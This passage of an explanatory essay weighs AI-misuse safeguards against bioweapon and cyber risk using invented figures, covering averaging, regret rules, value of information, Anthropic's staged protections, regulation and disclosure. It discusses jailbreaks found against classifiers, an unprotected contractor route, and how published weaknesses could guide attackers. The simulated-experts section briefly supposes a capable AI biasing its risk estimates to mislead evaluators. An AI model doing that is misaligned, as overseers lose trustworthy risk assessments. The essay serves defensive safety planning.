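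Defenders of worst-case rules reply that stated weights can be just as arbitrary. Barlevy points out that without a probability distribution, critics cannot show that the worst case is unlikely. Equal weights do not solve this, because they also impose a belief that may have no basis. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys a large literature on beliefs that no single probability distribution can express. Brock and colleagues generally favour averaging, but accept that probabilities over models are sometimes too poorly defined for averaging to make sense.

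Not every worst-case choice implies a set of weights. Barlevy notes that in the forest puzzle, no set of probabilities for the road's location would make the path with the shortest guaranteed distance the best on average. Sims also objects that someone who follows a worst-case rule can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Barlevy answers that people who maximise expected value can fall into some traps of this kind too, and that how much this matters is partly a question of taste. Savage sided with the Bayesians, and in a preface written in 1971 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

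The Bayesian objection is stronger when someone presents a worst-case rule as a way to avoid judging probabilities, and the reply is stronger when someone treats a weight of 53% as a measurement. In the running example, a developer can avoid both mistakes if it is confident only that the weight on novice uplift is between 17% and 62%, because averaging and regret then both favour screening.

Outside that range, caution increases expected deaths. For the panel member at 69%, choosing screening would add 300 expected deaths a year but halve the maximum regret. That could be a reasonable trade for someone who thinks their own weight might be badly wrong. For someone who gives novice uplift 90%, screening would add about 1,110 expected deaths a year, and a general wish to be cautious would not justify that.

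## What to do when the top safeguard still differs

After a developer has averaged its risk models and tested the choice without weights, its advisers may still want different safeguards. In the running example, the panel member who gives novice uplift 69% wants query blocking, while the members who give it 33% and 53% want synthesis screening. Arguing further about who is right may not help, because some disagreements don't affect the choice, and others matter less if the developer can buy two safeguards or change its mind later.

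The developer can take the following steps in order, and stop as soon as one of them settles the choice.

1. Find the step in the causal chain that makes the rankings differ, and work out how many deaths depend on it.
2. Check whether anyone's model weight is close to a break-even point, or whether people's weights fall on both sides of one.
3. If there is money for two safeguards, compare pairs.
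4. Estimate how much a study would improve the choice, and compare that with the harm from waiting.
5. Start with whatever is quick and easy to reverse, and write down in advance which results would change the choice.

### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Analysts who rank safeguards differently often disagree about several numbers, only some of which affect the ranking. To find out which ones do, they can start with one analyst's risk model, replace its numbers one at a time with the other analyst's, and note when the top safeguard changes.

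Suppose two analysts both accept the novice-uplift model and agree that screening would prevent 45% of the deaths that AI adds. The first thinks that AI adds 10,000 deaths a year and that query blocking would prevent 60% of them, so query blocking prevents 6,000 deaths and screening 4,500. The second thinks that AI adds 2,000 deaths a year and that query blocking would prevent 40%, so screening leads by 900 to 800. If the first analyst adopts the second's total, query blocking still leads, by 1,200 to 900. If the first analyst keeps the higher total but adopts the second's percentage, screening leads by 4,500 to 4,000. The analysts can therefore stop arguing about the size of the threat and pay testers to find out whether query blocking prevents more or less than 45% of the deaths.

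In the running example, the disputed step is how much harm AI adds through each group. This step matters because the wrong choice between query blocking and screening leads to 1,500 or 2,400 additional deaths a year.

Other gaps are too small to matter. If two safeguards differed by 100 deaths a year in every risk model, and the estimates could easily be wrong by several hundred, the developer should choose the one that is quicker to build or less of a burden on honest users.

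### Checking the break-even points

Vetted access is the best single safeguard only at weights below 17%, well below the range given by the middle half of the panel, so the developer can drop that option unless it can afford two safeguards. The break-even point between screening and query blocking is 62%, which is inside that range, so the choice between those two still depends on the disputed weight.

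The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether anyone needs to settle it. Panel members whose weights ranged from 25% to 55% would all choose screening, despite the 30-point spread. If their weights ranged from 58% to 66%, they would split over the choice even though the spread was only 8 percentage points.

The second panel would lose little on average by choosing either option. At 66%, query blocking prevents about 170 more expected deaths a year than screening, and at 58% it prevents about 140 fewer. But either safeguard could still turn out to be much worse than the other, which is a reason to consider buying both.

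### Choosing a pair

Suppose the developer has money for two safeguards. The simplest assumption is that each one removes its usual share of whatever harm gets past the other. Query blocking and screening then remove 78% of the harm from novices (1 − 0.4 × 0.55), or 7,800 deaths. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table. All the figures are invented.

| Pair | Deaths prevented, novice-uplift model | Deaths prevented, expert-acceleration model | Average at equal weights | Maximum regret |
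|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query blocking and vetted access | 6,600 | 3,840 | 5,220 | 1,200 |
| Query blocking and screening | 7,800 | 3,300 | 5,550 | 1,500 |
| Vetted access and screening | 5,325 | 4,800 | 5,063 | 2,475 |

Query blocking and screening are the pair with the highest average at equal weights, and at any weight on novice uplift above about 38%. Below that, vetted access and screening do better. Screening is in the best pair at every weight, so the whole panel can agree to fund it, even the member who puts 69% on novice uplift and would have chosen query blocking as a single safeguard. The remaining question is what to add to screening, and only the member at 33% would choose vetted access over query blocking.

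Minimising maximum regret leads to a different choice, query blocking with vetted access. No weight on novice uplift would put that pair first on average, because it beats query blocking with screening only when the weight is below 31%, and it beats vetted access with screening only when the weight is above 43%.

This pair ranks first under the regret rule because it combines the best safeguard for novices with the best one for trained teams, so it falls moderately short in both risk models, by 1,200 and 960 deaths. Each of the other pairs is the best in one model but falls short by more than 1,200 deaths in the other. Being the best in one model improves a pair's average but not its maximum regret, which is its largest shortfall.

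Buying one safeguard for each risk model limits the loss if the preferred model is wrong, but it gives up a lot of expected benefit here because screening already works well in both models. With equal weight on each model, the developer would prevent 330 fewer expected deaths a year in order to reduce its largest possible shortfall by 300.

Even a developer that assigns no weights to the models has a reason to avoid this hedge. It could instead hold a lottery with a 60% chance of funding query blocking and screening and a 40% chance of funding vetted access and screening. The lottery would prevent an expected 6,810 deaths in the novice-uplift model and 3,900 in the expert-acceleration model, more in each case than funding query blocking and vetted access. The remaining argument for the hedge is that the developer may care about the actual shortfall rather than the expected one, and a lottery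 does not limit the actual shortfall to 1,200.

### When safeguards overlap or attackers switch

Multiplying the effects assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but two safeguards on the same AI model may fail together. For example, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an access system in which vetted organisations can receive exemptions from some of the classifiers. Someone who lied to pass the vetting could get past both the vetting and those classifiers.

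If query blocking and vetted access overlapped completely, the pair would prevent only as many deaths as the better of the two in each risk model, 6,000 in one and 3,600 in the other. Its maximum regret would rise to 1,800, and the regret rule would select query blocking and screening instead. With half that overlap, the two pairs would tie.

Overlap does not always count against pairing query blocking with vetted access. If all three safeguards overlapped completely, any pair would protect only as well as its stronger member. This pair would then do at least as well as the others in both risk models, because it includes the best safeguard for each. The developer therefore needs to know which safeguards overlap, and testers can help by trying to get past two at a time.

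Attackers who switch to another company's AI model are a bigger problem. Suppose half of the people stopped by safeguards on the developer's model can get equally good help elsewhere. Query blocking and vetted access together would then prevent only 3,300 deaths in the novice-uplift model and 1,920 in the expert-acceleration model. Screening alone would prevent 4,500 and 3,000, at half the cost. Query blocking and screening together would prevent 6,150 and 3,150, so that pair has the highest average at equal weights and the smallest maximum regret.

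This favours pairing a safeguard on the AI model with one outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that more than 50 experts at a roundtable in June 2025 reached a similar view. Some worried that AI would give more people access to dangerous biology, and others that it would make sophisticated actors more capable. Participants thought safeguards on AI models were necessary but insufficient, because attackers can use other tools, and they favoured adding defences in the DNA supply chain and in emergency response.

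Some participants described monitoring and emergency response as "no-regret" measures because they reduce the damage in many different scenarios. This is a looser meaning of regret than the one used here, by which screening has a maximum regret of 1,500 deaths even though it helps in both risk models. Broadly useful measures can also work badly in practice. BioWatch, a US government programme to detect biological attacks on cities, repeatedly raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes.

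A list of how each safeguard could fail would make these comparisons easier. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 workshop where participants listed how a range of measures could fail and what each depended on. Two measures that depend on the same supplier or the same identity check probably overlap.

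### What it is worth to know which risk model is right

If the causal models still disagree about which safeguard ranks first, the developer can gather more evidence. The value of information is how much that information would improve the decision on average.

Start with a perfect study, one that always reveals which risk model is right, and a developer that can afford a single safeguard. Without the study, at equal weights, the developer funds screening and prevents an expected 3,750 deaths a year. With it, the developer has an even chance of learning that the novice-uplift model is right, in which case it funds query blocking and prevents 6,000, and an even chance of learning that the expert-acceleration model is right, in which case it funds vetted access and prevents 3,600. The average is 4,800, so perfect information is worth

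4,800 − 3,750 = 1,050 deaths prevented a year.

*Value of Information* (2017) explains that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new data, including data from a study of this question.

For an imperfect study, the developer works out what it would do after each possible result. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) gives the general formula, which in words is

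value of a study = average, over its possible results, of the best expected benefit after each result − best expected benefit now.

Suppose a study has an 80% chance of a positive result if the novice-uplift model is right and a 30% chance if the expert-acceleration model is right. If the two models have equal weight, the calculation has four steps.

1. The chance of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%.
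2. A positive result raises the weight on novice uplift to 0.4 ÷ 0.55 = 73%. Query blocking then prevents an expected 4,527 deaths a year and screening 4,091, so the developer chooses query blocking.
3. A negative result lowers the weight to 0.1 ÷ 0.45 = 22%. Screening then prevents 3,333 and vetted access 3,133, so the developer keeps screening.
4. The average is 0.55 × 4,527 + 0.45 × 3,333 = 3,990, which is 240 more than 3,750.

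The study is therefore worth 240 deaths prevented a year, less than a quarter of the value of perfect information. All of the study's value comes from a positive result, since a negative one would leave the choice unchanged. But there is a 15% chance that the study comes out positive even though the expert-acceleration model is right, in which case the developer would give up a safeguard that prevents 3,000 deaths for one that prevents 600.

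The same study is worth more to some people than to others.

| Weight on novice uplift | Best single safeguard now | Value of perfect information | Value of the study | Result that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Screening | 900 | 80 | Negative, to vetted access |
| 50% | Screening | 1,050 | 240 | Positive, to query blocking |
| 53% | Screening | 1,080 | 300 | Positive, to query blocking |
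| 69% | Query blocking | 920 | 310 | Negative, to screening |
| 90% | Query blocking | 300 | 0 | None |

Perfect information is worth most at the break-even weight of 62%, where it would prevent about 1,150 more deaths a year. At 90%, the study has no value because the person would choose query blocking whatever it found, though perfect information would still have some value. A panel that cannot agree on a weight therefore cannot agree on the study's exact value, but the study would have some value for everyone in the middle half of the panel. The study's value can also depend on how the developer makes decisions. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) treats the value of information as specific to the decision rule when there is a set of possible probabilities instead of one.

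Studying a single number may not help in choosing a safeguard, even when the number is important. Suppose there is an even chance that half of the people stopped by query blocking or vetted access could switch to another AI model. At equal weights, screening is the best single safeguard whether or not they could switch, so finding out would not change the choice. For the panel member at 69%, query blocking would prevent 300 more deaths a year than screening if attackers cannot switch, but screening is better if they can. That person should fund screening for now, but finding out would let them prevent an average of 150 more deaths a year.

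Buying two safeguards instead of one also reduces the need for information. With equal weights on the two models, perfect information would prevent an expected 750 deaths a year if the developer has money for two safeguards, down from 1,050 if it has money for one, because the best pair already does reasonably well in both models. If the developer could afford all three, a study wouldn't help it choose, because it would buy them all anyway.

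### The cost of waiting

A developer can easily overestimate a study's value by forgetting what happens while it runs. Suppose the invented study takes a year and the safeguards would be useful for ten years. At equal weights, the developer has three options.

| Plan | Expected deaths prevented over ten years |
|---|---|
| Fund screening and do no study | 37,500 |
| Fund nothing for a year, then choose using the result | 35,910 |
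| Fund screening now, run the study and switch if it is positive | 39,660 |

Waiting for the study's result is the worst plan, because it prevents 3,750 fewer deaths in the first year than funding screening without a study, and only 240 more in each later year. The safeguards would have to stay useful for about 17 years before waiting prevented more deaths overall.

Acting while the study runs is better than either alternative if switching safeguards costs little. Switching from screening to query blocking after a positive result would prevent about 440 more deaths a year, or about 3,900 over the remaining nine years. If abandoning screening and building query blocking would cost more than that benefit is worth, the developer should keep screening whatever the result, and the study would not be worth doing.

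The study also costs money. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) explains that data is worth obtaining only if its expected value exceeds its cost. Here, that comparison includes the deaths that the same money could have prevented if spent on a safeguard.

AI progress reduces the value further, because results go out of date. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. If the invented study's result stayed useful for two years instead of nine, its total value would fall from 2,160 deaths prevented to 480. A quick test of one disputed step, such as a set of trial DNA orders, may therefore be a better use of money than a large trial that takes a year or more.

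### Acting in stages

When the developer has to act before it knows which risk model is right, it should prefer choices it can undo. It can loosen a strict classifier in a few weeks, but it cannot take back dangerous advice it has already given or recall an open model that people have downloaded. This favours starting with strict protections and relaxing them as evidence comes in.

The argument for strict safeguards has limits, because they also do some irreversible harm. Suppose that blocking queries delays medical research enough to cause 300 deaths a year, and that it prevents 6,000 deaths a year if the AI model is dangerous and none if it is not. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If the delay caused 3,000 deaths a year, the chance would have to be above 50%, so a developer that ignores the harm from blocking will block too much.

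A quick safeguard can also cover the time it takes to build a slower one. If query blocking could start at once and screening took two years to build, query blocking alone would prevent an expected 16,500 deaths over the first five years at equal weights, and screening alone would prevent 11,250. Using query blocking until screening was ready and then switching would prevent 17,850, though the developer would have to pay for both while it built the screening.

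The developer should write down which results would change its choice before any results arrive. In the running example, a developer with equal weights could fund screening now, commission the study, switch to query blocking if the result is positive, and keep screening if it is negative. The plan also needs a default in case the study is late or unclear. Without one, both supporters and opponents of the current safeguard can always ask for more evidence.

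Forecasters can say in advance how a trial's result would change their risk estimates. When Parry and colleagues asked them about hypothetical repeats of the Active Site trial, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of volunteers succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if half did. A developer could collect estimates like these for each risk model before a trial starts, and check afterwards whether its advisers changed their weights as they had said they would.

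Conditions based on test results are safer than conditions based on dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI not to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched one by April 2025. The median expert thought this ability would raise the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. A developer that had planned to review its safeguards in 2030 would have been about five years late.

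### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic faced this kind of doubt in May 2025, when it released the AI model Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that reached its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 reached that threshold, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for the protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

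The evidence at the time was mixed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. An earlier laboratory trial with an older version of Claude found no sign that the model helped, but it included only eight people and fairly basic tasks. The company described the danger as unlikely but very serious, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the danger was.

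Anthropic's protections mostly followed the novice-uplift model. They relied on classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons. Specialists had told the company that AI would add to the risk mainly by helping with long processes that require repeated conversations. Anthropic therefore focused on stopping jailbreaks that work reliably across many questions, and did not try to block every commonly available fact.

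Anthropic said it acted before it was sure because it wanted the protections to be ready before it needed them and because it expected to improve them through use. The second reason is a good argument for acting early, since a company that waits learns less about how its safeguards fail. Before the launch, a rewards program for outside testers and other attempts to break the classifiers had already revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company found ways to fix.

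Anthropic also said it might turn the measures off if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. But by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a large laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported did not settle the question. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

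Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintain or improve on the 2025 protections, so the precaution has become a minimum. This is reasonable if newer models are more dangerous and the costs are modest, as Anthropic judged them to be. It also shows that a safeguard that is easy to switch off in principle can stay on indefinitely. The condition for removing this one was a conclusion that the available tests could not support. A specific test result and a review date would have been easier to act on.

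The protections also covered less than the company had thought. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that August that the classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had believed, and it raised its risk rating from very low to low for the models it had in February.

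Estimates of the share of harm a safeguard removes should allow for such gaps. If one in ten attackers in the novice-uplift model could reach an AI model through an unprotected route, query blocking would remove 54% of the harm instead of 60%, and its break-even weight against screening would rise from 62% to about 73%. The panel member whose weight is 69% would then prefer screening. Anthropic's first risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, and more accurate tests of the classifiers would not have revealed this missing step in the causal chain.

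Anthropic staged its safeguards more deliberately for a later model, Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. In August 2026 it introduced a retrained classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests.

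This time the company was also worried about skilled attackers, including state programmes. A classifier that blocks nearly everything doesn't need to distinguish their requests from ordinary research, so it can prevent far more of the harm from trained teams than the 10% in the running example. But it also blocks requests from honest biologists. After the August change, Fable 5 still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic planned to vet professional researchers and give them access. Strict blocking followed by vetted access uses the two safeguards in sequence, which is easier to justify than choosing one permanently.

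Anthropic used a similar approach for cyber misuse. Its *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes the release of Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, first to a small group of people who defend computer systems. Staged access may work better for cyber misuse than for biology, because cyberattacks are common enough for a company to learn from them before it widens access.

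A plan with conditions fixed in advance is useful only if the company keeps to it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that readers could easily have thought it was binding. A developer needs some freedom to revise its conditions because the risk models behind them may turn out to be wrong. It can keep that freedom and still be held to its plan if it publishes the conditions before the results arrive and has to explain any later change to someone outside the team that wants the change.

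## Reporting the ranking and checking someone else's

Outsiders can hold a developer to its plan only if they can redo the ranking behind it. They need the causal chain in each risk model, the benefit of each safeguard under each model, the weight given to each model and who set it, the break-even weights, the decision rule, and the results that would change the decision. All of this fits on half a page. The sample report below continues the running example, and every figure in it is invented.

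| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Fund synthesis screening, out of three safeguards that cost the same |
| Novice-uplift model | Untrained people learn from AI how to make a known weapon, get the material and attack. AI adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. |
| Expert-acceleration model | Trained teams use AI for design and troubleshooting, order the material and attack. AI adds 6,000 expected deaths a year. |
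| Deaths prevented a year (novice-uplift model / expert-acceleration model) | Query blocking 6,000 / 600; vetted access 1,500 / 3,600; screening 4,500 / 3,000 |
| Model weights | 53% on novice uplift (middle half of the panel: 33% to 69%). The panel gave starting weights before it saw the benefits. The developer's analysts then updated them for the Active Site trial and its reanalysis. |
| Break-even weights on novice uplift | Vetted access is best below 17%, screening from 17% to 62%, query blocking above 62% |
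| Rule | Highest average benefit: screening 3,790, query blocking 3,460, vetted access 2,490 |
| Dissent | The panel member at 69% would choose query blocking |
| What would change the choice | Switch to query blocking if the planned study is positive, or if test orders show that suppliers stop less than 38% of the harm from trained teams, instead of 50% |

Readers can check the averages with a calculator, and those who disagree with the panel can compare their own weight with the break-even row. The 38% in the last row is the share at which query blocking would overtake screening at the panel's median weight. It differs from the 35% in the earlier stress test, which compared screening with vetted access in the expert-acceleration model alone.

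A longer version should list the evidence for each number and how confident the analysts are in it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a record like this so that people maintaining a risk model could see which assumptions a new result had undermined. They thought that events such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack should prompt an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough.

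### Signs of a faulty ranking

A reviewer can start by asking which risk models the developer considered and left out. If someone chose the set to favour one safeguard, that safeguard will rank first under nearly every model, and the models will differ in their numbers but hardly at all in who attacks or how. A very good safeguard could produce the same pattern, so the reviewer should merge the near-duplicates, add the most plausible risk model in which the favoured safeguard does badly, and work out how much weight that model would need to change the choice. For example, if a developer recommended query blocking using only novice-uplift models, adding the expert-acceleration model with a weight of about 38% or more would change the choice, and the developer would have to explain why that model deserves less.

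Weights chosen after someone has seen the results tend to fall just past a break-even point and to be reported without a date or a range. With a 63% weight on novice uplift, query blocking beats screening by only 57 deaths a year out of about 4,000. An honest panel could arrive at 63%, so the reviewer should ask for each member's dated answers. It is a bad sign if several members changed their weights after seeing the benefits and most of those changes favoured the winning safeguard.

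Double counting is harder to spot, because an analyst can properly use one trial both to set a risk model's weight and to revise its parameters. The weight should depend on how well the unrevised model predicted the trial's result. Suppose an analyst cuts the deaths in the novice-uplift model from 10,000 to 6,000 to fit a disappointing trial, and a specialist then gives the revised model a weight of 75%. Query blocking now needs a weight of 73% to beat screening, so it still ranks first. The revised model already fits the trial, so the trial gives no further reason to doubt it. But if the analyst also applies the trial's likelihood ratio of 2 against novice uplift, the weight falls to 60% and screening ranks first. A sign of double counting is a trial cited as evidence for both the weights and the parameters, with no record of what the risk model predicted beforehand.

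A single average can also hide opposite rankings. If the developer published only the averages in the specimen, screening would appear about 10% better than query blocking. Readers would not learn that screening prevents 1,500 fewer deaths in one risk model and 2,400 more in the other. A reviewer should be suspicious of any ranking that gives one number per safeguard and ask for the results in each risk model.

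### AI-simulated experts

Some analysts now ask language models to play the part of experts and supply estimates. Specialists who understand current AI as well as biology or hacking are scarce and expensive, while a simulated panel can estimate hundreds of parameters in an afternoon.

Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with the nine human specialists in their cyber study. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. But the simulated experts often gave much lower estimates of how much AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their estimates of total risk were therefore lower, and the gap grew as the tasks the AI could do became harder. The simulated experts were also more certain than the humans.

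Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the simulated experts understated the harm more in one risk model than in the other, the difference could change which safeguard ranks first.

The usual mistake is to treat 20 simulated experts as 20 independent opinions. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of r, then n of them are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 20 simulated experts and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two. The signs are a large panel, a narrow range of answers and a single AI model behind all of them. The reviewer should count all the characters played by one AI model as one opinion, repeat the exercise with other companies' AI models, and compare a sample of the answers with those of human specialists. Even AI models from different companies share much of their training data, so their agreement is weaker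 evidence than agreement between people who worked separately.

Jackson and colleagues mention promising studies in which simulated experts' estimates correlated highly with those of humans. A high correlation does not show that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were all half the human figure would correlate perfectly. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the analyst is asking an AI system how dangerous systems like it are. A capable system might recognise the purpose of the question and bias its answer. Policymakers may also distrust even accurate results. A developer can reasonably use simulated experts to find out which parameters affect the ranking, and then ask human specialists about those parameters.

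### What the rules require in late 2026

The most detailed requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed this chapter.

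Measure 3.3 of the code commits companies to modelling each systemic risk with at least "state-of-the-art" methods, building on scenarios they have developed. Under Measure 3.4, they estimate the probability and severity of the harm, though a label such as "moderate" is enough. They report the results to the EU's AI Office, along with the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the AI model and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. They also have to describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would fail, which is close to the last row of the specimen.

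California's law, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), is less specific and does not tell developers how to assess catastrophic risk. Developers that train the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model of this size, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

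New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley (*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The bill's text requires nearly the same summaries as California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

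| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company model the risk? | Yes, with "state-of-the-art" methods | It must assess the risk by a method it chooses | Same as California |
| What does the public get? | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Summaries of the assessments and results | Same as California |
| What does the regulator get? | The full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them | Summaries of assessments of the company's internal use of its AI models | Same as California |
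| Must the company use alternative risk models? | No | No | No |

So none of the three calls for alternative risk models. The EU code comes closest because it requires scenarios, but it lets the company decide how many are appropriate. A company could write five scenarios in which novices misuse its AI model and none in which trained teams do. The scenarios could also all happen in the same year, so even a varied set does not show what the company would do if its main account of misuse were wrong.

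The code might come to require alternatives without any change to its text. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling, and that the field has not agreed on one. If using several risk models became the accepted standard, as participants in their workshop expected, the AI Office could argue that a company with only one had not met it.

The two state laws' definition of catastrophic risk affects which risk models a company would build. The laws cover AI that gives anyone, whatever their training, "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Fifty is far below the 10,000 deaths in Righetti's estimates, so the laws include smaller attacks that poorly equipped people might manage. They cover cyberattacks only when an AI model carries them out without meaningful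 human oversight. An AI model that makes a human hacker ten times faster appears to fall outside this part of the definition, so a company that assessed only what the laws cover could leave out most cases of AI speeding up expert hackers.

Illinois has passed a law similar to these state rules, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But the state rules may not last. In September 2026 senators were negotiating a federal bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe AI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

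### How much to disclose

A complete table of benefits shows attackers which route is least guarded. If the table says that query blocking removes only 10% of the harm from trained teams, a trained attacker learns that the classifiers are a weak obstacle and can find hints about how to get past them in the explanation of that figure.

Disclosure can reverse the ranking. Suppose the developer's report named the DNA suppliers that had failed test orders, and half the attackers screening would have stopped went to those suppliers instead. Screening's average benefit would fall from 3,790 deaths prevented a year to about 1,900, below query blocking's 3,460.

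Secrecy has drawbacks too. Murray and colleagues published their numbers despite great uncertainty so that other experts could find exactly where they disagreed, which is difficult when a company publishes only a word such as "low". Some weaknesses are already public. Anthropic has disclosed that it designed one of its classifiers to stop novices making known weapons, so attackers would learn little from a table showing that such classifiers do less against trained teams.

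Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. Jackson and colleagues' participants wanted developers to share the main findings widely and to reserve detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to outsiders than its numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. In the running example, the public could see a general description of the causal chains, the ranking in each risk model, the weights and the break-even points. The regulator and reviewers would also get the full table and the test results behind it. Only the few people fixing a weakness would need the names of suppliers or the wording of a jailbreak.

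Readers who see only the structure cannot redo the ranking, because it also depends on the amounts of harm. The developer can partly solve this by publishing ratios. The ratio of query blocking's advantage over screening in the novice-uplift model to its disadvantage in the expert-acceleration model is 5 to 8. From this, readers can calculate that the two safeguards break even when the novice-uplift model has a weight of 8/13, without learning how many deaths either safeguard prevents. Readers would still have to trust the ratio, so a reviewer with access to the full table should confirm it.

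Companies can also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. California and New York let companies redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but require them to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules discourage the crudest abuses, but they don't help a reader who cannot judge whether a justification is true.

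Developers also stay silent for fear of lawsuits, since reporting a gap before they have a fix may create evidence against them. Workshop participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect companies that disclose such risks in good faith. A company could report a gap and then leave it open, so the protection should probably expire if the company does not act within a set time.

### Who should check

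Someone outside the company needs to see the material that can't be made public. Some workshop participants thought that developers should have to produce at least the baseline risk models, and that outside evaluators should be able to validate, challenge or extend them with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues suggest research on assigning reviewers at random, which would stop a company from picking a sympathetic one.

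The EU code partly does this. Companies include any available reports from their outside evaluators, explain how they chose those evaluators, and give reasons if they used none. California and New York require a company to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but set no minimum.

The main objection to these reviews is that too few people are qualified to do them. If the reviewers helped to run the trials or sat on the panel that set the weights, their agreement adds little. Reviews also take time, during which a safeguard may go unfunded, and each additional reader of the full table could leak it.

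A permanent international body could ease the shortage of reviewers but might be too cautious about alarming conclusions. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independently built models. They also noted that its need for consensus exposes it to political pressure and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates.

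A small review is still useful if the reviewers receive the causal chains first, then write down their own weights and any risk model they think is missing before they see the developer's table of benefits.
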